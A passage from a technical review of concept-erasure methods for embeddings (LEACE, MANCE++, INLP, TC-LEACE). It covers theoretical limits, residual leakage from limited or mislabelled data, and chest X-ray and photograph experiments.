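| LEACE | 18.3 | 18.6 | 5 of 39 |
| LEACE and spread projection | 9.6 | 8.9 | 16 of 38 |
| IGBP | 9.5 | 9.4 | 4 of 38 |
| Obliviator | 4.3 | 4.0 | 13 of 39 |
| MANCE alone | 5.3 | 2.0 | 20 of 39 |
| MANCE++ | 1.6 | 0.0 | 32 of 37 |

The averages include only settings in which a method stayed within the damage limit, and the number after "of" in the last column shows how many there were. LEACE did less damage than MANCE++, staying within one point in 38 settings compared with 33, but it left far more of the concept for a nonlinear classifier to find. Sycophancy was an exception, since Avitan and colleagues found that linear methods had already solved it. MANCE++ helped most with gender, which is strongly associated with profession. With up to five points of damage allowed,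 it reduced the classifier to chance for 12 of the 13 models.

On the photographs, LEACE, INLP and IGBP left 4 to 7 points of leakage. MANCE++ could erase all 40 attributes with at most three points of damage when the attributes to preserve were the least correlated with the erased one, and 34 when they were the most correlated. Each setting had only 300 test images, so one point of damage is about three images per attribute.

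The comparison probably favors the iterative methods. They produce a new set of vectors in every round, and the researchers chose the best round using the same test data they used to report results, while LEACE produces only one set. The comparison with Obliviator is also uncertain, because it stays within the one-point limit in all 39 settings according to one table in the paper but in only 13 according to another.

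To test the hypothesis, Avitan and colleagues ran MANCE++ without restricting moves to the neighbours' directions. Leakage rose to between 6 and 10 points, and far fewer settings stayed within the damage limits. This supports staying near the data. However, the altered version also used one step size for every vector instead of a separate limit for each, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of direction from that of distance.

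### How much information can survive

Complete protection against every classifier requires the erased representation to be statistically independent of the concept. Chowdhury, Dubey and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure*, derive an upper limit on how much information can remain. Write x for the original representation, z for the concept and r for the erased representation. The mutual information I(r; x) measures how much r reveals about x, and the entropy H(x | z) measures how much uncertainty about x remains once z is known. Perfect erasure implies

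I(r; x) ≤ H(x | z)

The eraser computes r from x alone, so the information r contains about x is the sum of its information about the concept z and its information about x given z. Perfect erasure makes the first term zero, and the second is at most H(x | z).

The paper assumes finitely many possible representations and concept values, with more representations than concept values. It also assumes that no representation occurs in more than one concept group, so x always determines z. The unavoidable loss is then the entropy of the concept label, which is one bit for a binary concept with equally common groups. This is a small loss for a representation that contains many bits.

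For example, suppose four representations are equally common: female nurse, male nurse, female doctor and male doctor. Each carries two bits of information. Merging the two nurses into one output and the two doctors into another hides gender completely and keeps one bit, the most possible under that constraint.

But merging the female nurse with the male doctor, and the male nurse with the female doctor, also hides gender and keeps one bit. The profession is impossible to predict from that bit. The bound limits the total information but doesn't ensure that what remains is useful.

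According to Chowdhury and colleagues, an eraser can reach the limit if the groups' distributions contain the same set of probabilities, even if they assign them to different representations. The eraser can then map each group one-to-one onto a shared set of outputs. If the distributions differ in other ways, perfect erasure is still possible but loses more information. Both cases require knowing the distributions, which the researchers had to estimate from samples when they tested their method on real embeddings with up to 3,072 dimensions.

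A more pessimistic theorem, from *Does Representation Intervention Really Identify Desired Concepts and Elicit Alignment?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), states that any perfect eraser changes the representations more than replacing them all with their average would, unless its output is constant. The original two-dimensional example contradicts this. If the groups are Gaussian, x₂ is independent of the concept, so mapping (x₁, x₂) to (0, x₂) erases the concept perfectly. The mean squared change from this mapping is 2, compared with 3 from replacing every point with the average.

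### The reply from linear erasure

Perfect nonlinear erasure is therefore possible in principle, but the practical methods have no guarantee. *LEACE* contains a proof that covers every linear predictor, while the results for nonlinear erasers depend on which attackers researchers tried. Kernelized erasure looked fairly successful until researchers recovered gender with a different kernel. Avitan and colleagues likewise note that they measured their figures with a fixed type of probe, and a stronger attacker might recover more.

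LEACE makes only small edits and is also easier to use. It takes a few seconds, while MANCE takes about eight minutes on a modern graphics processor. LEACE's output has the same number of coordinates as its input, so researchers can put the edited vectors back into the model. Avitan and colleagues note that Obliviator's output may not fit back into the model.

Hiding a concept from nonlinear classifiers may also do little more than linear erasure to reduce the biased associations that motivated it. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* measured how much more closely men's names than women's names were associated with science rather than art. The score fell from 1.56 to between 0.71 and 0.75 with every kernel, including the linear one. But Iskander and colleagues found that IGBP lowered the score on this test to 0.19, while R-LACE left it at 0.77. Better nonlinear erasure can therefore weaken such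 associations further, although the two methods scored almost the same on their test comparing mathematics with art.

### Why using the label can backfire

LEACE's one guarantee against nonlinear attackers is that it cannot make a concept easier to predict for an attacker with unlimited data and computing power. This holds because LEACE is a fixed function of the representation, so identical inputs produce identical outputs whatever their labels. Oracle LEACE lacks this guarantee because it shifts each example according to its true label.

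Suppose a representation has one coordinate, which is always 0 or 1. Half the examples have the concept. The coordinate is 1 for 60% of those examples and 40% of the rest, so no classifier can be right more than 60% of the time. The group means are 0.6 and 0.4, so oracle LEACE subtracts 0.1 from every example with the concept and adds 0.1 to every other example, which makes both means 0.5.

But the examples with the concept now lie at −0.1 and 0.9, and the rest at 0.1 and 1.1. The concept is linearly guarded, yet a nonlinear classifier can identify it perfectly because the two groups share no values. Ordinary LEACE would map every example to 0.5, which removes all information about the concept.

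EleutherAI saw the same effect in preliminary experiments, where neural networks trained from scratch on data edited with oracle LEACE often predicted the concept better than networks trained on the original data. The group therefore suggests using oracle LEACE mainly inside models with fixed parameters, which cannot learn to detect the traces that the shifts leave.

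## What remains when the concept direction is estimated from limited data

LEACE's guarantee against linear classifiers covers only the examples it was fitted on. The group means of a sample differ a little from those of the population, so some of the concept remains in new examples, where a linear classifier can find it. How much remains depends mainly on the number of fitting examples and the number of dimensions.

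### The size of the residual

In the two-dimensional example, the true mean difference is (2, 0). Suppose the estimate from 50 examples per group is (2, 0.2), which is a typical error for that sample size. Removing the estimated direction by orthogonal projection leaves (0.02, −0.20) of the true difference, and the best linear classifier then has an AUROC of 0.56 on new examples. If the groups were twice as far apart with the same error, the estimate would be (4, 0.2) and the projection would leave (0.01, −0.20). In both cases, the remaining difference is about as long as the error in the estimate.

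He and colleagues derive the general result in whitened coordinates, where each coordinate has a variance of about 1 within a group and the coordinates are uncorrelated:

1. Let δ be the true mean difference. A sample of n examples, of which a share p have the concept, gives the estimate δ + ξ, where ξ is the sampling error.
2. In each coordinate, the mean of the group with the concept has variance 1/(np), and the mean of the other group has variance 1/(n(1 − p)). The variance of ξ in each coordinate is the sum of the two, 1/(n p(1 − p)).
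3. The eraser deletes the direction of δ + ξ, so nothing of that vector survives. Whatever survives of δ must therefore cancel whatever survives of ξ, and the two have the same length.
4. If the concept is strong, the deletion removes only about one dimension's worth of ξ. The squared length of the residual is then about (d − 1)/(n p(1 − p)).

The result doesn't depend on how strong the concept is. A stronger concept makes the estimated direction more accurate, but the same error in that direction also leaves more of the concept behind, and the two effects cancel.

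To express the residual as an AUROC, suppose that both groups are Gaussian and that an attacker knows the residual's direction exactly. Scores along that direction have variance 1 within each group, and the group averages differ by the length of the residual. The difference between two random scores, one from each group, has variance 2, so the AUROC is

Φ(√((d − 1) / (2n p(1 − p))))

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below t. The table gives the results for 768 dimensions.

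| Fitting examples | Squared residual, balanced groups | AUROC, balanced groups | AUROC, 5% have the concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.07 | 0.89 | above 0.99 |
| 10,000 | 0.31 | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| 100,000 | 0.03 | 0.55 | 0.61 |

Ten times as much data shortens the residual only by a factor of 3.2. Reducing the AUROC to 0.51 with balanced groups takes about 2.4 million examples. Rare concepts need even more data because the mean of the smaller group is less certain. If 5% of examples have the concept, a sample of 10,000 gives only as much precision as about 1,900 balanced examples.

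The formula overstates the residual for weaker concepts, since a projection in whitened coordinates can't increase the difference between the groups. If D is the squared length of δ and V is the squared length of the sampling error, a better approximation in many dimensions is DV/(D + V). If the groups are 2 standard deviations apart, the best linear classifier has an AUROC of 0.92 before erasure. An eraser fitted on 1,000 balanced examples lowers that to about 0.82, and one fitted on 10,000 lowers it to 0.65. If the groups are only 0.3 standard deviations apart, an eraser fitted on 1,000 examples lowers the AUROC only from 0.584 to 0.583, because the estimated direction is almost pure noise.

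### Why real attackers do worse

A real attacker has to estimate the residual's direction from labelled examples, and that estimate is noisy too. He et al. therefore treat their formula only as a rough upper reference.

An attacker with limited data can do much worse than the residual would allow. Suppose the eraser was fitted on 10,000 balanced examples in 768 dimensions, and the attacker estimates the remaining difference between the group means, in whitened coordinates, from 2,500. The squared residual is 0.31, but the squared error in the attacker's estimate is about 1.23, so most of the direction it finds is noise. Its expected AUROC is about 0.57, compared with 0.65 if there were no estimation noise. With 10,000 examples, it would reach about 0.61.

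An auditor with few labelled examples may find almost nothing, while someone with more data could recover considerably more from the same vectors. A linear probe that scores close to 0.5 on new data therefore does not show that the population means are equal.

### Mislabelled examples

He et al. assume that the labels are correct, but their argument extends to random labeling errors. Suppose the groups are equally large and a random share e of the labels in each is flipped. The mean difference between the recorded groups shrinks from δ to (1 − 2e)δ but keeps its direction, as in the two-dimensional example. The sampling error stays about the same, so the squared residual grows by a factor of about 1/(1 − 2e)².

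| Labels that flip | Squared residual grows by a factor of | AUROC with 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0.65 |
| 10% | 1.6 | 0.69 |
| 20% | 2.8 | 0.74 |
| 30% | 6.3 | 0.84 |

The last column again assumes 768 dimensions and an attacker who knows the residual's direction. Mislabelling 10% of the examples does as much harm as throwing away 36% of them. More data can make up for this, so a large sample with some random labelling errors may be better than a small one with perfect labels.

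Systematic mistakes can leave a residual however many examples annotators label. If they overlook chest tubes in dark images, for example, brightness contributes to the estimated mean difference, and the residual can be as long as that contribution. A probe trained and tested on the fitting data with its recorded labels can't detect either kind of mistake, because the eraser makes the means of the recorded groups equal.

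### Whether a second projection helps

Suppose someone fits a mean-based eraser such as LEACE on n examples and finds that a probe still beats chance on m new ones. One response is to fit a second eraser on the new examples and delete another direction. The derivation above also predicts how well this works, although He and colleagues don't consider this case.

After the first projection, the squared residual is about (d − 1)/(n p(1 − p)). The second projection has to estimate that residual from m examples, with a squared error of about (d − 1)/(m p(1 − p)). Entering these two quantities as D and V in DV/(D + V) gives

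(d − 1) / ((n + m) p(1 − p))

Projecting out one direction estimated from n examples and a second estimated from another m leaves the same residual as a single projection fitted on all n + m examples. Deleting two estimated directions also deletes every weighted sum of them, including the mean difference estimated from the pooled data. With two samples of 10,000 balanced examples in 768 dimensions, either procedure lowers the reference AUROC from 0.65 to 0.61, but the two-step procedure deletes one more dimension.

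Fitting a second mean-based eraser on the same data changes nothing, because the first eraser already made the group means of that sample equal, leaving no direction to delete.

When the sample is small, a probe can succeed on new data after one projection even if the concept has only one direction, as happened in the August 2026 experiments on counting INLP's rounds. In the dispute between INLP and single projections, such success is therefore not enough to show that the concept has a second direction.

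Refitting a single projection on all the data removes as much of the concept as repeating the projection on fresh data, and it does less damage. Supporters of INLP are right that one round may not be enough, but a second projection makes sense mainly when the original vectors are no longer available, for instance because a hospital kept only the erased ones.

### Three attackers on the same photographs

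In the experiment with celebrity photographs, a linear probe scored exactly 0.5 on the eraser's fitting data. On new people, linear attackers averaged 0.538 to 0.554 and a neural network averaged 0.863 to 0.903. He and colleagues used 161,840 photographs of 8,142 people, which they had set aside until their analysis plan was final. In each of five rounds, they kept a fifth of the people for testing and used about 80% of the rest to fit the eraser and 20% to train the attackers. The representations had 768 dimensions.

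The probe's score of 0.5 is not evidence that the concept is gone, because fitting the eraser on the same data guarantees that score. The probe would also have scored 0.5 if the eraser had been fitted on only ten photographs or on randomly assigned labels.

Sampling error accounts for much of the linear attackers' success on new people. Each eraser was fitted on roughly 93,000 photographs, and the attackers trained on about 23,000. If all the photographs were independent, an attacker that compared group means would have an expected AUROC of about 0.52 for a balanced attribute and 0.55 for one that 5% of people have. The measured averages are towards the upper end of that range. One likely reason is that many photographs show the same person, so they aren't independent. For an attribute that rarely changes between photographs, the effective sample size is closer to the number of people, about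 4,700. A linear score can also rank examples better than chance when the groups have equal means but differently shaped distributions.

The neural network's result is far too high for sampling error to explain. With almost 100,000 fitting examples, the information LEACE doesn't target is a much bigger problem than estimation error.

With smaller samples, it is harder to distinguish linear information left by estimation error from nonlinear information, because a neural network can use both. Avitan and colleagues compared LEACE with nonlinear erasers, fitting each eraser for celebrity photographs on only 1,200 images. With 768 dimensions and balanced groups, the upper reference at that size is 0.87. The 4 to 7 points of leakage they measured after LEACE may therefore include some estimation error as well as nonlinear information.

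### How projection leaves traces of the labels

Someone who wants to publish an erased dataset might fit the eraser on that same dataset so that its group means are equal. *What Happens to a Dataset Transformed by a Projection-based Concept Removal Method?* (Johansson, 2024) shows that this creates a new problem.

His theorem concerns mean projection and a classifier that assigns each example to the group with the nearer mean. After the projection, both groups have the same mean. Leaving out one example and recomputing the means moves its own group's mean away from it but doesn't change the other group's mean, so the classifier assigns the example to the wrong group. For example, if one group has points at −1, 0 and 1 on a line, leaving out the point at 1 moves that group's mean from 0 to −0.5. The other group's mean is still 0, which is closer to the left-out point.

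The classifier is thus wrong about every example except those exactly at the group mean. Johansson reports that its accuracy was exactly zero in every test he ran. Its predictions are still as informative as correct ones, because anyone who knows all the labels except one can work out the last by reversing the prediction.

Johansson also tested INLP on product reviews labelled as positive or negative. He represented each review either by weighted word counts or by a BERT vector, applied INLP to the whole dataset, and then tried to predict the labels by cross-validation, repeatedly training a classifier on most of the data and testing it on the rest. With word counts, accuracy fell almost immediately to zero, where chance would give 50%. With BERT, it also fell far below chance, but this took more rounds of INLP, especially in larger datasets.

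In the projected data, an example's nearest neighbour usually had the opposite label. Johansson therefore tried to recover the labels with anti-clustering, which divides the examples into groups whose members are as different from one another as possible. The method often reconstructed the original groups perfectly without using any labels, and it worked best when there were many more dimensions than examples. It could also recover labels that had nothing to do with the original vectors, because the projection had added information about the labels.

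Johansson doesn't explain why the dimension matters, but counting equations suggests a reason. Setting the group means equal gives one equation per coordinate, with the labels as unknowns. If there are fewer examples than dimensions, these equations usually have only one solution, apart from swapping the two groups. Someone could then calculate every label from the erased vectors. If there are many more examples than dimensions, the equations have many solutions and reveal much less about the labels.

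Common tests can miss these traces. Johansson found that the maximum mean discrepancy between the groups steadily decreased with each round of INLP. The groups became more alike by that measure, even as the arrangement of individual examples contained more information about the labels.

A linear probe therefore tends to score below chance when researchers train and test it on different parts of the data used to fit the eraser, and above chance when they train and test it on new data. Only the second score estimates how much of the concept remains in new examples. Johansson notes that the problem disappears if researchers fit the projection on separate data. They then have to accept that some of the concept remains.

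### Errors in the covariance matrix

LEACE also needs an estimate of the covariance matrix, which has 295,296 distinct entries for 768 dimensions. Errors in this estimate don't change how much of the concept the best linear attacker can recover, because they don't affect which direction the eraser deletes. That attacker can therefore recover the same amount of the concept after mean projection, LEACE or SPLINCE when all three are fitted on the same sample.

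The covariance matrix affects how far the points move. In the two-dimensional example, LEACE's mean squared change of 1.36 is the sum of 1 from bringing the group means together and 0.36 from noise within the groups. For roughly Gaussian data, errors in the covariance matrix multiply the noise contribution by about 1/(1 − d/n). If a 768-dimensional representation had the same two contributions, the mean squared change would rise only to 1.39 with 10,000 fitting examples, but to about 2.55 with 1,000.

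An orthogonal projection needs no covariance matrix, and its mean squared change in the example is 2, so it would make a smaller edit than LEACE if there were fewer than about 1,200 fitting examples. This threshold depends on how strongly the coordinates are correlated, but LEACE's advantage over mean projection always requires enough data to estimate those correlations.

The same instability affects other uses of whitening. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) examines whether whitening helps probes avoid misleading cues, such as the background in a photograph of a bird. When the number of dimensions is close to the number of examples, the sample has almost no variance in some directions. Whitening divides by the standard deviation, so it greatly magnifies these directions, and a probe can then use them to memorise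 its training examples.

In an experiment with 1,000 artificial training examples, one coordinate followed the label and another followed a misleading cue, which matched the label in 90% of the training examples but only half of the test examples. The remaining coordinates were noise. Whitening with the ordinary sample covariance performed poorly when there were about as many noise coordinates as training examples, but it worked when there were fewer or many more.

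The usual remedy is shrinkage, which replaces the estimated variances with less extreme values. Holstege and colleagues used a nonlinear version that adjusts the variance along each principal direction separately. In the artificial data, whitening with shrinkage gave nearly perfect accuracy when there were fewer noise coordinates than examples. Beyond that point, it still did much better than no whitening. But on three real datasets, shrinkage didn't significantly improve on ordinary whitening. On the largest, with 206,175 training examples, the two performed almost identically.

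These experiments tested probes and did not test erasers. LEACE undoes its whitening, which returns the magnified directions to their original scale, but how far it moves each point still depends on the unstable matrix. In a GitHub discussion, the developer norabelrose reported switching LEACE's code library to a linear shrinkage formula designed for samples with many dimensions and many examples. Shrinking the covariance matrix can make the edit smaller and more stable, but it can't correct an error in the mean difference, and the best linear attacker recovers just as much as before.

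### Evidence from samples of different sizes

The main experiments in *LEACE* don't vary the size of the fitting sample. For each language model, the researchers fitted the erasers on about 4.2 million tokens (words or pieces of words) and evaluated them on another 4.2 million. LLaMA 7B has 4,096 dimensions, so the upper reference is about 0.52 for a balanced binary concept and 0.59 for a part of speech that makes up 1% of the tokens. The true values are probably somewhat higher, because tokens from the same text aren't independent. Such large samples are practical because LEACE can update its means and covariances as the data arrive, without storing the vectors.

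Hospitals have far less data. He and colleagues fitted their erasers on X-rays that included only about 100 with a chest tube but no collapsed lung. They used TC-LEACE, which equalises the means separately for patients with and without a collapsed lung. Among patients without a collapsed lung, linear attackers reached an AUROC of 0.635 to 0.666 on new images, depending on the image model. When the researchers fitted the eraser on the released images instead, the range fell to 0.497 to 0.539. Most of the linear leakage in this group therefore came from estimation error. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sample size, because the second fit used more images and also included the test images.

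A simulation in the same paper, with 64 dimensions, varies the sample size more directly. He and colleagues had derived a formula for how much an eraser reduces task performance if it makes the group means exactly equal. With 625 fitting examples per dimension, the formula's average error was 0.003 in AUROC. With about 31 examples per dimension, it overestimated the loss by 0.017 to 0.029, because the eraser had left part of the concept in the new data, along with task information that depended on it. Adding the measured residual to the formula reduced the error to between 0.001 and 0.003. An eraser fitted on a small sample may therefore appear to preserve task performance better because it has removed less of the concept.

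## What remains, and what is lost, when the concept and the task are associated

LEACE and SPLINCE make the concept groups' averages equal over the whole dataset. Among examples with the same task label, the averages can still differ, and fitting the eraser on more data doesn't change that. He and colleagues prove that if the concept and task labels are associated, any eraser that equalises the overall averages must either leave such differences or destroy everything a linear classifier could use for the task.

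### Splitting the concept's covariance

The proof starts from the law of total covariance. Let q be the share of examples with a positive task label, and let s₁ and s₀ be the shares of task positives and task negatives that have the concept. Write c₁ and c₀ for the cross-covariances with the concept label inside those two task groups, and t for the cross-covariance with the task label. The overall cross-covariance with the concept is then

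c = q c₁ + (1 − q) c₀ + (s₁ − s₀) t

The first two terms come from differences between the concept groups within each task group, and the last comes from the task. X-rays with a chest tube differ on average from those without one partly because most X-rays with a tube show a collapsed lung, and this difference would remain even if the tube were invisible.

In the two-dimensional example, suppose again that both labels are balanced and match in 80% of cases, and that the task covariance is (0.5, 0.25). Then s₁ − s₀ is 0.6, so the task contributes 0.6 × (0.5, 0.25) = (0.3, 0.15) to the concept covariance. The part within task groups is (0.2, −0.15), which brings the total to (0.5, 0). LEACE deletes the horizontal direction, which is parallel to neither part.

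If each label shifts the representation by the same amount whatever the other label is, the four groups have the following averages.

| Group | Share of examples | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Concept and task | 40% | (1.25, 0.31) |
| Concept only | 10% | (0, −1.25) |
| Task only | 10% | (0, 1.25) |
| Neither | 40% | (−1.25, −0.31) |

After LEACE, the output depends only on x₂. Among all examples with the concept, x₂ averages 0.8 × 0.31 − 0.2 × 1.25 = 0, and the average is also 0 among examples without the concept. But among task positives, x₂ averages 0.31 with the concept and 1.25 without it. Among task negatives, it averages −1.25 with the concept and −0.31 without it. Anyone who knows the task label can therefore use x₂ to guess the concept.

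### Why an eraser cannot meet both conditions

The same equation holds for the edited vectors after any erasure. Linear guardedness requires c to be zero, which leaves

q c₁ + (1 − q) c₀ = −(s₁ − s₀) t

If the labels are associated and the edited vectors still have any covariance with the task label, the right-hand side is nonzero. At least one of c₁ and c₀ is then nonzero, so the concept is not linearly guarded in the corresponding task group. If an eraser instead sets both c₁ and c₀ to zero, the overall covariance is (s₁ − s₀)t, and the concept is not linearly guarded overall.

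Suppose a linear score averages 1 for images with a collapsed lung and 0 for the others, whether or not the patient has a tube. In the hospital data, collapsed lungs are much more common among images with a tube, so this score averages 0.88 for those images and 0.11 for the rest. Linear guardedness requires the two averages to be equal. A useful linear score can then meet this requirement only by scoring patients with the same diagnosis differently depending on whether they have a tube.

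An eraser can avoid the conflict if the concept and task labels are not associated. Even then, LEACE may leave concept differences within task groups, because it deletes only one direction for a binary concept and the differences within the two groups, c₁ and c₀, can point in different directions.

SPLINCE keeps t unchanged by design, so the right-hand side of the equation keeps its full size and the conflict remains. In the example, SPLINCE stretches x₂ but leaves the points within each task group in the same order as LEACE does.

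Making the edited vectors fully independent of the concept doesn't help either. He and colleagues prove that if the task labels are associated with the concept and the edited vectors are independent of it, any score that still predicts the task must depend on the concept within at least one task group.

Suppose that 80% of women and 20% of men in a dataset are nurses, and the rest are doctors. An eraser replaces each person's representation with a single "yes" or "no". Among women, it gives "yes" to 62.5% of the nurses and none of the doctors. Among men, it gives "yes" to all the nurses and 37.5% of the doctors. Half the people of each gender get "yes", so the answer alone doesn't help predict gender. If women and men are equally common, 70% of nurses and 30% of doctors get "yes", so it does help predict profession. But the answer can reveal gender when the profession is also known, because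 a nurse with "no" must be a woman and a doctor with "yes" must be a man.

A representation that is independent of the concept can still reveal it when combined with the task label, even if the concept and task labels are independent of each other. Suppose the two labels are independent fair coin flips, and the representation is their exclusive-or, which is 1 if exactly one label is 1 and 0 otherwise. The representation alone gives no information about the concept, but together with the task label it determines the concept exactly.

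### What the task label already reveals

Someone who knows a patient's diagnosis can make a reasonable guess about whether the patient has a chest tube without seeing any embedding. He and colleagues call this imputation. In their hospital data, 39% of images with a collapsed lung also show a tube, compared with about 1% of the others. Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues (2024), in *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning*, had called the same thing fundamental leakage, because nobody can share a task label while hiding what can be inferred from it.

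Conditional leakage is the information a representation carries about the concept beyond what the task label provides. It exists when the representation still depends on the concept among examples with the same task label. To measure it, He and colleagues give the attacker the true task label along with the edited vector. They compute the AUROC separately in each task group, then average across groups, weighting each by its number of pairs of one example with the concept and one without. The task label alone scores 0.5 on this conditional AUROC because it is the same for every example in a group.

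Over the whole population, the task label alone can achieve an AUROC of

½ + ½ |share of task positives with the concept − share of task positives without it|

Each share is the proportion of that concept group with a positive task label. The formula comes from comparing one random example from each concept group. If their task labels differ, the attacker uses the association to guess which example came from which group. If the labels match, the comparison is a tie. In the hospital data, this ceiling is 0.886.

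If the erased vectors reveal nothing about the concept beyond what the task label does, no attacker can identify the concept more accurately than the task label alone allows. Some researchers therefore compare an attack's accuracy with that ceiling. Eid, Slim and colleagues (2026) do this in *Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure* for a system that compresses images or speech before sending them over a noisy channel. On celebrity photographs, the task was to detect a smile and the concept was whether the person was male. A neural network identified the concept from the erased vectors with 54.8% accuracy, below the 58.0% possible from the smile label alone. The researchers concluded that the vectors revealed no more about the concept than the task prediction did.

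He and colleagues object that although exceeding the ceiling in this test proves conditional leakage, staying below it doesn't rule leakage out. Erasure can make an attacker rank examples from different task groups badly without changing its ranking within each group. In the two-dimensional example, the ceiling is 0.80. If the four groups are Gaussian with the same covariance, x₂ scores only 0.52 for the concept over the whole population after LEACE, but −x₂ scores 0.80 within each task group.

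Eid and colleagues also report that an attacker with only the system's task predictions reached 57.4%, more than the attacker with the vectors. The attacker with the vectors was therefore probably weaker than it could have been.

### How TC-LEACE works

TC-LEACE sets the covariance with the concept to zero within each task group and lets the overall covariance be whatever the task makes it. He and colleagues derive it by applying ordinary LEACE to a different concept, made of two numbers:

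1. For task positives, the first number is the concept label minus its average in that group, z − s₁. For task negatives, it is 0.
2. For task negatives, the second number is z − s₀. For task positives, it is 0.

The representation's covariance with the first number is q c₁, and its covariance with the second is (1 − q) c₀. LEACE deletes both directions, so the concept groups have equal averages within each task group. LEACE makes the smallest mean squared change of any affine map that meets its condition, so TC-LEACE does the same for the new condition. TC-LEACE deletes at most two directions, and how far it moves each point depends on the covariance matrix of the whole dataset.

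Fitting TC-LEACE requires examples labeled for both the concept and the task, but applying it doesn't require either label. By contrast, the system of Eid and colleagues fits a separate LEACE projection for each task class during training and selects one using a predicted task label. In *Efficient fair PCA for fair representation learning*, Kleindessner, Russell and colleagues (2023) had also changed the target by fitting a projection only to examples with a positive task label, which leaves examples with a negative label unprotected.

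In the two-dimensional example, c₁ and c₀ both equal (0.2, −0.15), so TC-LEACE deletes one direction. Its output depends only on 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂, which averages 1 for task positives and −1 for task negatives, whether or not the concept is present. The mean squared change is 0.64, less than half of LEACE's 1.36. The table shows the AUROC that linear scores achieve under the same Gaussian assumption.

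| What the score predicts | Before erasure | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| Concept, all examples | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| Concept, within task groups | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

TC-LEACE leaves the concept easier to predict over the whole population, but only because it leaves the task easier to predict. The representation's covariance with the concept is then exactly (s₁ − s₀)t, which is what would remain if the representation contained information about the concept only through the task.

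### Chest tubes and collapsed lungs

He and colleagues tested both erasers on CANDID-PTX, 19,237 chest X-rays from Dunedin Hospital in New Zealand. Experts had outlined the collapsed lungs and chest tubes. A collapsed lung appears in 3,196 images and a chest tube in 1,423. Both appear in 1,253 images, so only 170 show a tube without a collapsed lung.

The main experiment used RAD-DINO, a model trained on chest X-rays, to encode each image as 768 numbers. The researchers split the patients the same way they split the people in the celebrity photographs, and trained the task classifiers on the same data they used to fit the eraser. The attackers were a logistic regression and a small neural network, and the researchers used whichever did better on validation data.

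| Measure (AUROC) | Before erasure | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Chest tube, all images | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Chest tube, within task groups | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Chest tube, within task groups, linear attacker | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |

After LEACE, the vectors passed two common audits. A linear probe scored 0.5 on the fitting data, as it must, and the attack over all images scored 0.804, below the ceiling of 0.886. But among patients with the same diagnosis, attackers could still predict fairly well who had a tube.

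TC-LEACE recovered about three quarters of the linear task performance lost under LEACE, while the conditional AUROC stayed about the same (difference −0.004, 95% interval −0.021 to 0.014). In an audit over all images, however, TC-LEACE would have appeared to leak more than LEACE, because the result would have included information about the concept that is already available from the diagnosis.

LEACE mostly harmed the detection of collapsed lungs in patients who had been treated with a tube. Before erasure, a linear classifier distinguished collapsed lungs with a tube from images with neither condition with an AUROC of 0.949. LEACE reduced this to 0.614, whereas for collapsed lungs without a tube the AUROC fell only from 0.886 to 0.808. Linear guardedness had forced the classifier to give patients with a tube lower scores, to offset the fact that most of them have a collapsed lung. After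 TC-LEACE, the AUROC was 0.887 for collapsed lungs with a tube and 0.854 for those without one. TC-LEACE therefore did more than let the classifier use the tube as a shortcut, since neither group in the second comparison has a tube.

A neural network performed the task almost as well after either eraser because it could recover most of the task information nonlinearly. After LEACE, the network's score for a collapsed lung also ranked patients by tube status with an AUROC of 0.880, almost the ceiling. LEACE had therefore largely hidden the association between tube and diagnosis from linear classifiers without removing it. A hospital whose recipients train neural networks would gain much less from switching to TC-LEACE, about 0.006 in task AUROC.

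The results with two other image models were similar. TC-LEACE again removed about three quarters of the linear task loss, but the conditional AUROC was higher than after LEACE, by 0.025 with one model and 0.023 with the other. Both increases were statistically detectable, though below the margin of 0.0785 that the researchers set using attackers trained on shuffled labels. With only the neural-network attacker, the increases were 0.010 and 0.004, too small to distinguish from zero.

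### Entanglement without sampling error

In the main experiment, attackers could exploit both sampling error and the conflict between the two targets. He and colleagues separated these effects in their second test by fitting the erasers on the released images, while the attackers still trained on other patients. The table gives the linear attackers' AUROC with RAD-DINO.

| Eraser and fitting data | No collapsed lung | Collapsed lung |
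|---|---|---|
| LEACE, other patients | 0.608 | 0.604 |
| TC-LEACE, other patients | 0.651 | 0.594 |
| LEACE, released images | 0.564 | 0.530 |
| TC-LEACE, released images | 0.502 | 0.483 |

Fitted on the released images, LEACE made the overall averages exactly equal, but linear attackers could still partly detect the concept within both task groups. The proof implies that more fitting data would not fix this. TC-LEACE reduced the attackers' performance to about chance. But with only about 100 fitting images that showed a tube without a collapsed lung, it did worse than LEACE in that group on new patients, even though it had the right target.

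With this fit, which removed sampling error, a neural-network attacker reached a conditional AUROC of 0.740 after LEACE and 0.655 after TC-LEACE. The right target therefore also helped against a nonlinear attacker, but it didn't stop the attack. Johansson showed that the projection can leave traces of the labels in the data, so fitting on the released data is not a complete solution for a hospital either.

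### Subtracting too much

Another method regresses each embedding on the protected attributes and subtracts the predicted part. *Post-hoc Orthogonalization for Mitigation of Protected Feature Bias in CXR Embeddings* (Weber, Ingrisch and colleagues, 2023) applied it to age, sex and race in two large collections of chest X-rays. With one image model, the AUROC for predicting a patient's sex fell from 0.979 to 0.507. Disease detection performance changed by less than two percent in the cases the paper highlights, and rose for some embeddings.

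Those tests used linear classifiers over all patients. When He and colleagues applied the method to chest tubes, it made the tubes easier for a neural-network attacker to detect among patients with the same diagnosis. The attacker's conditional AUROC rose from 0.877 to 0.944 with RAD-DINO, and from 0.814 to 0.880 and from 0.803 to 0.946 with the other two models.

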